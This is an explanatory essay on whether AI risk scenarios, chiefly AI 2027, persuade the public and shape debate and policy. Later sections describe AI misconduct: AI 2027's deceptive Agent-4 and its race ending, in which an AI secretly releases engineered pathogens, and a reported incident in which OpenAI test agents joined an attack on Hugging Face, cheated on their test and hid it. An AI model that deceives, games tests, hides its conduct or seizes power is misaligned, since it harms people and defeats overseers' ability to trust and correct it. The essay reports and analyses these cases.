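AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy", and the results were noisy. As a control, some participants read that AI might contribute substantially to making music, presented as an argument that AI threatens humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. The way participants entered their answers also affected how often they changed them. For example, it is hard to select the same number twice with a slider.

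The reversal in the first poll still matters for anyone who hopes to persuade people with a scenario. *AI 2027* has two endings but doesn't list the best objections after each chapter. Someone who reads it and then a good reply may end up less worried than before, and an experiment that tested only the response to the scenario would not detect that.

In 2016 Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, ran one of the few experiments to check whether an effect lasted. He assigned more than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

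The four essays on AI did significantly better than the placebo but not significantly better than one another. Some readers may have answered to please a writer they liked, and about a third of participants didn't return for the second survey. Participants were also very different from the general public, since only about 2% had never heard of the AI risk debate. The AI systems they had in mind were much weaker than today's.

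Together these studies suggest that one text or talk can shift people's views a little, and probably shifts newcomers' views more. None of them tested a dated scenario with actors, causes and consequences. Johanna Roniger's experiment, the largest on articles about catastrophe, varied only the articles' tone. For a fair test, researchers would randomly assign people to read the race ending of *AI 2027*, the same argument without the story, or an essay on something else. They would ask readers for a probability and a time period, then ask again a month later, after showing half of them a rebuttal.

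Researchers know even less about how scenarios affect experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points out that earlier surveys hadn't asked AI experts which safety arguments and scenarios they found most plausible. Its own survey found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to AI safety ideas. The Harvard result suggests that such people are persuadable, but their technical knowledge might make them quicker to spot a weak step in a scenario.

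### Thirty-two people and five British futures

The British government showed AI scenarios to members of the public but did not measure whether their beliefs changed. After the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its original set of five AI futures in 2023, the research company Thinks brought together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. They discussed the futures in person and then met again online. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) reports what they said.

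| Future in the 2023 set | What happens | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Anyone can use powerful but unreliable models | Largely plausible, and frightening |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and the public turns against them | Inevitable |
| AI "Wild West" | Many actors, including criminals, run moderately capable systems | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly |
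| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable systems spread through the economy, and one may be too general to test fully | Mixed views on plausibility, and the most open fear of the unknown |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than people expected | The favourite, though people disagreed on whether it was realistic |

The participants worked through the consequences of particular events. When they read that automation would make the economy grow, they asked how it could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. They wanted to use profits from AI to pay for retraining. Discussing the scenario in which anyone could use a powerful model, one person said that terrorism could kill more people than medicine would save, and wanted access to be less open. Some participants thought the government could relax its constraints a little if AI fell short of expectations.

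In the workshops, the same people wanted different rules depending on which of the five futures had happened. A poll that asks whether people support "regulation of AI" misses these differences because it gets one answer for all five. The workshop results are the best sign so far that a scenario can turn a general worry into a request that an official could act on.

But 32 people can't represent a country, and GO-Science says it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked. The five scenarios also deliberately emphasised problems. The organisers reminded participants of this throughout, but people still found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The scenarios can't fully explain this, because participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them.

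### A nuclear war on television

In 1983, researchers had a much better opportunity to measure the effect of a scenario. On 20 November, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film that follows people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched. ABC had publicised the film for weeks, so researchers could interview people before and after the broadcast.

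Many commentators expected The Day After, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, to turn the public against nuclear weapons or President Ronald Reagan. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions on defence policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also used interviews from before and after it, found that the film and the surrounding news coverage mainly affected how much people thought about nuclear war.

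Americans had lived with the threat of nuclear war for more than 30 years, and most already thought such a war would be terrible. People who favoured disarmament and people who favoured deterrence could each see the film as support for their own position. A story about AI might change beliefs more, because people know less about AI and those new to a subject seem the easiest to persuade. It would have the same difficulty changing views on policy, since people who agree that an AI takeover would be terrible can still disagree about whether to pause AI development or try to win the race.

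*The Day After* did affect Ronald Reagan, who saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. People sometimes credit the film, but in the same diary entry Reagan concluded that the US needed a deterrent. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in the intervening years and wanted a deal, probably mattered far more than the film.

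### Who paid attention to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks after its April 2025 publication. Another 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

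These figures come from the authors, and many visitors to a long web page leave after a paragraph, but few forecasts reach an audience that large. There is strong evidence that *AI 2027* attracted attention, but weaker evidence that it did so because it was specific. Jacob Coxon's thread drew far more views in September 2026, although he and his colleagues gave a number without a story.

A scenario may be better at holding the attention of people who already follow the subject. One YouTube channel went through *AI 2027* page by page, and viewers left 575 comments. The forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, both poker players, discussed whether an AI could manipulate people as easily as it does in the story. Silver argued that good players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker, where you know everyone is trying to trick you, and harder in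 life, where you sometimes have to trust people.

Nothing suggests that this interest changed the wider public's priorities. The authors didn't expect it to. They pointed out in 2025 that even climate change was the top problem for only 1% of Americans in a recent Gallup survey.

### Arguments about single steps

The best evidence that specific scenarios affect the debate comes from what critics wrote. Critics of *AI 2027* could point to a step in the scenario and explain why it would fail, while someone who disagrees with "AI could kill us all" can only say that it couldn't or that it is unlikely.

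Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, chose the step in which AI speeds up AI research. Newman calculated that the scenario needs research to go about 250 times faster, and objected that a single bottleneck would prevent this. His objection relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction *f* of a job can't go any faster, then however fast the rest becomes,

maximum speed-up = 1/*f*.

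If 10% of AI research has to proceed at its old speed, research as a whole can go at most ten times faster. For a 250-fold speed-up, that share can't exceed 0.4%.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that if an AI is better than the best humans at every part of research, no part has to wait for humans, and the remaining limit is the computing power needed for experiments. He suggested that a typical employee of an AI company gets perhaps a tenth as much from the same computing power as the best employee does. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would get 100 times as much as that employee. Greenblatt thought it reasonable to expect the pattern to continue that far beyond human ability because it doesn't seem to weaken within the human range.

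The two men did not settle their disagreement, but it had become narrow enough to study. Someone could measure how much more the best researchers achieve with the same computing power, and whether that advantage shrinks near the top. It would be hard to arrive at that question by comparing two people's p(doom) estimates.

Other critics questioned other steps in the scenario. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that Donald Trump's tariffs could make an advanced AI data center 15% to 17% more expensive. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that the tariffs would cause only a short delay, because the computing power used for the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year, or 17% in about six weeks. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked why Agent-4, the scenario's deceptive AI, doesn't fight back when the committee moves to cut off its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He said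 that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, and that readers who disagreed could take this as a reason to doubt the hopeful ending.

At least one critic, a writer called Yitzi, replied with a story, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay superintelligence into the next decade. The team accepted that this could happen, and that even if each such shock was unlikely on its own, it could be more likely than not that at least one would occur.

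*AI 2027*'s authors chose which replies to publicise, so their collection probably makes the debate look more orderly than it was. People also argued about bottlenecks and self-improving AI long before 2025. *AI 2027* seems to have given critics and defenders a common text, so they could at least discuss the same event.

### Could people defend themselves?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote one of the most detailed replies, *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He noted that most critics had disputed how fast AI would improve, and he set that question aside. He objected that in the race ending, the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The same scenario has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that a world capable of that could also protect itself from a virus.

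In the race ending, the AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin listed technologies that would hinder such an attack. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of three, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce the spread 18-fold. Machines that constantly read the genetic material in the air would also make it hard for a new virus to spread unnoticed.

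Buterin thought that a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that holds only near the top of his range. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold reduction each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, enough for the disease to spread. An engineered virus could be worse. But Buterin argued that the defence didn't need to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

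He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can find security holes in their software before releasing it. A person facing a superhuman persuader could have their own, slightly less capable AI to warn them when someone was manipulating them.

Buterin acknowledged that all of this depends on local authorities controlling their own physical defences, and on the attacking AI being unable to hack them all at once or control what everyone reads and hears. Those conditions fail in the race ending. He expected that the world's second-strongest AI could install the sensors and filters, but in *AI 2027* the obvious candidate, the Chinese AI, has made a secret deal with the American one. By 2030 governments have handed power to the system that the two designed together. His disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore mainly about whether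 several independent AIs would exist and stay loyal to different people, rather than about air filters.

If Buterin is right that defence works best when no AI is far ahead, then sharing technology widely is safer than it looks, and helping one company or country win is more dangerous. He still favoured slowing the development of superintelligence, and thought a treaty on advanced hardware was the most promising way to do it. He agreed with the scenario that more time is needed, but disagreed about how to use it.

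### Two camps find what they disagree about

The most productive exchange was with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month as *AI 2027* and predicts slow, uneven change. The scenario's team replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the main disagreement was over self-improvement. The team expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that most of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

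In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps attended a two-day workshop, where they tried to find something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised that they couldn't. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two groups wrote for Asterisk that November with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, lists eleven points of agreement.

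They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything people do but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people move to other tasks when AI takes over one, but that things will not be normal at all if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that secret, rapid improvement inside a company would be dangerous. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

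The remaining dispute was about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create it in a laboratory by making language models bigger. In their view, it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. *AI 2027* says AI could do most of the work inside an AI company. Both sides accept that doing well on a benchmark is different from doing a job, but they disagree about how large the difference is.

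The two sides mostly discovered that they had agreed all along, which doesn't show that either persuaded the other. The *AI 2027* team had moved its forecasts later by then, but didn't credit its opponents for the change. *AI as Normal Technology* isn't a scenario, so two camps can evidently identify where they disagree when only one of them has written one.

The exchange is nonetheless good evidence that a scenario can change the content of an argument. The question changed from whether AI is an existential threat to whether AI can automate AI research without years of feedback from the outside world, and the two groups began working together on ways to measure which future was arriving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds a reason to test a scenario's social steps separately from its technical ones. Few people foresaw that some users would become attached to AI companions,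 and the many who expected AI to manipulate elections have mostly been wrong so far.

### The date in the title

Much of the argument was about when events would happen rather than how. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against them and complained that most offers were about whether AI would start improving itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. One of the first two bets they confirmed was also about timing. The entrepreneur Diego Basch staked $100 that AI would not outperform the best human programmers by the end of 2028.

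In the other, more original bet, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wagered that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Judges are to decide in April 2028. The team would have preferred conditional bets, such as on what would follow an intelligence explosion if one occurred. Those would have tested the scenario's mechanism regardless of its timing.

"AI 2027" has a year in its title, which helped to keep attention on the date. Of the twelve posts that the AI Futures Project published from the end of December 2025 to the start of October 2026, five were about when AI would reach its milestones or whether it was on schedule. Timing is a reasonable subject for forecasters, but a reader who remembers only "2027" will think the danger has passed on 1 January 2028, although the scenario's authors do not think that follows.

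### Vance, China and the Senate

The scenario's most powerful known reader is US Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. More than a year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) still cited this as a sign of the scenario's reach. When Douthat asked whether the US government would pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

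In *AI 2027*, the committee follows the same reasoning and keeps using Agent-4, and nearly everyone dies. Yet the story can also seem to support Vance's answer, because even in the hopeful ending OpenBrain needs a large lead over China before it can be careful. Two months after the interview, the White House published an AI plan whose title began with *Winning the Race*.

The scenario is not to blame for that, since American politicians wanted to beat China long before 2025. Nobody has surveyed readers about what lesson they took from it. But a vivid account of a race can evidently alarm someone without convincing them to stop racing. Buterin worried about a related conclusion, that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

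Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He didn't mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute talk, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, but he described the scenario's central step, in which AI companies automate their own research. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said people would then resemble the board of directors of a company whose entire staff was AI, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening.

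*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the hearing's central example was a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

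This incident had nearly everything that makes a scenario specific, and nobody could dismiss it as fiction. Kokotajlo used it to make his story believable. He said that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face numbered about a thousand, and that a company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

The discussion of China hardly changed. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared that the US would fall behind. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, challenged the assumption, shared by Vance and Ernst, that China would not hold back. He asked why a government that strictly controls the internet would let AI agents run wild in its own economy. A scenario writer would have to answer that question before deciding what China does next.

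The incident and the scenario also suggested different laws. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, an approach that suits a break-in with an identifiable victim. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a limit on the race. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%.

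The evidence that *AI 2027* has changed policy is weak. The scenario probably helped Kokotajlo get a hearing, but he was also a former OpenAI employee who had left in a public dispute, and the subcommittee was investigating an OpenAI incident. Transparency rules had many other supporters. A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research would be easier to trace to the scenario, because it would be meant to prevent a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.
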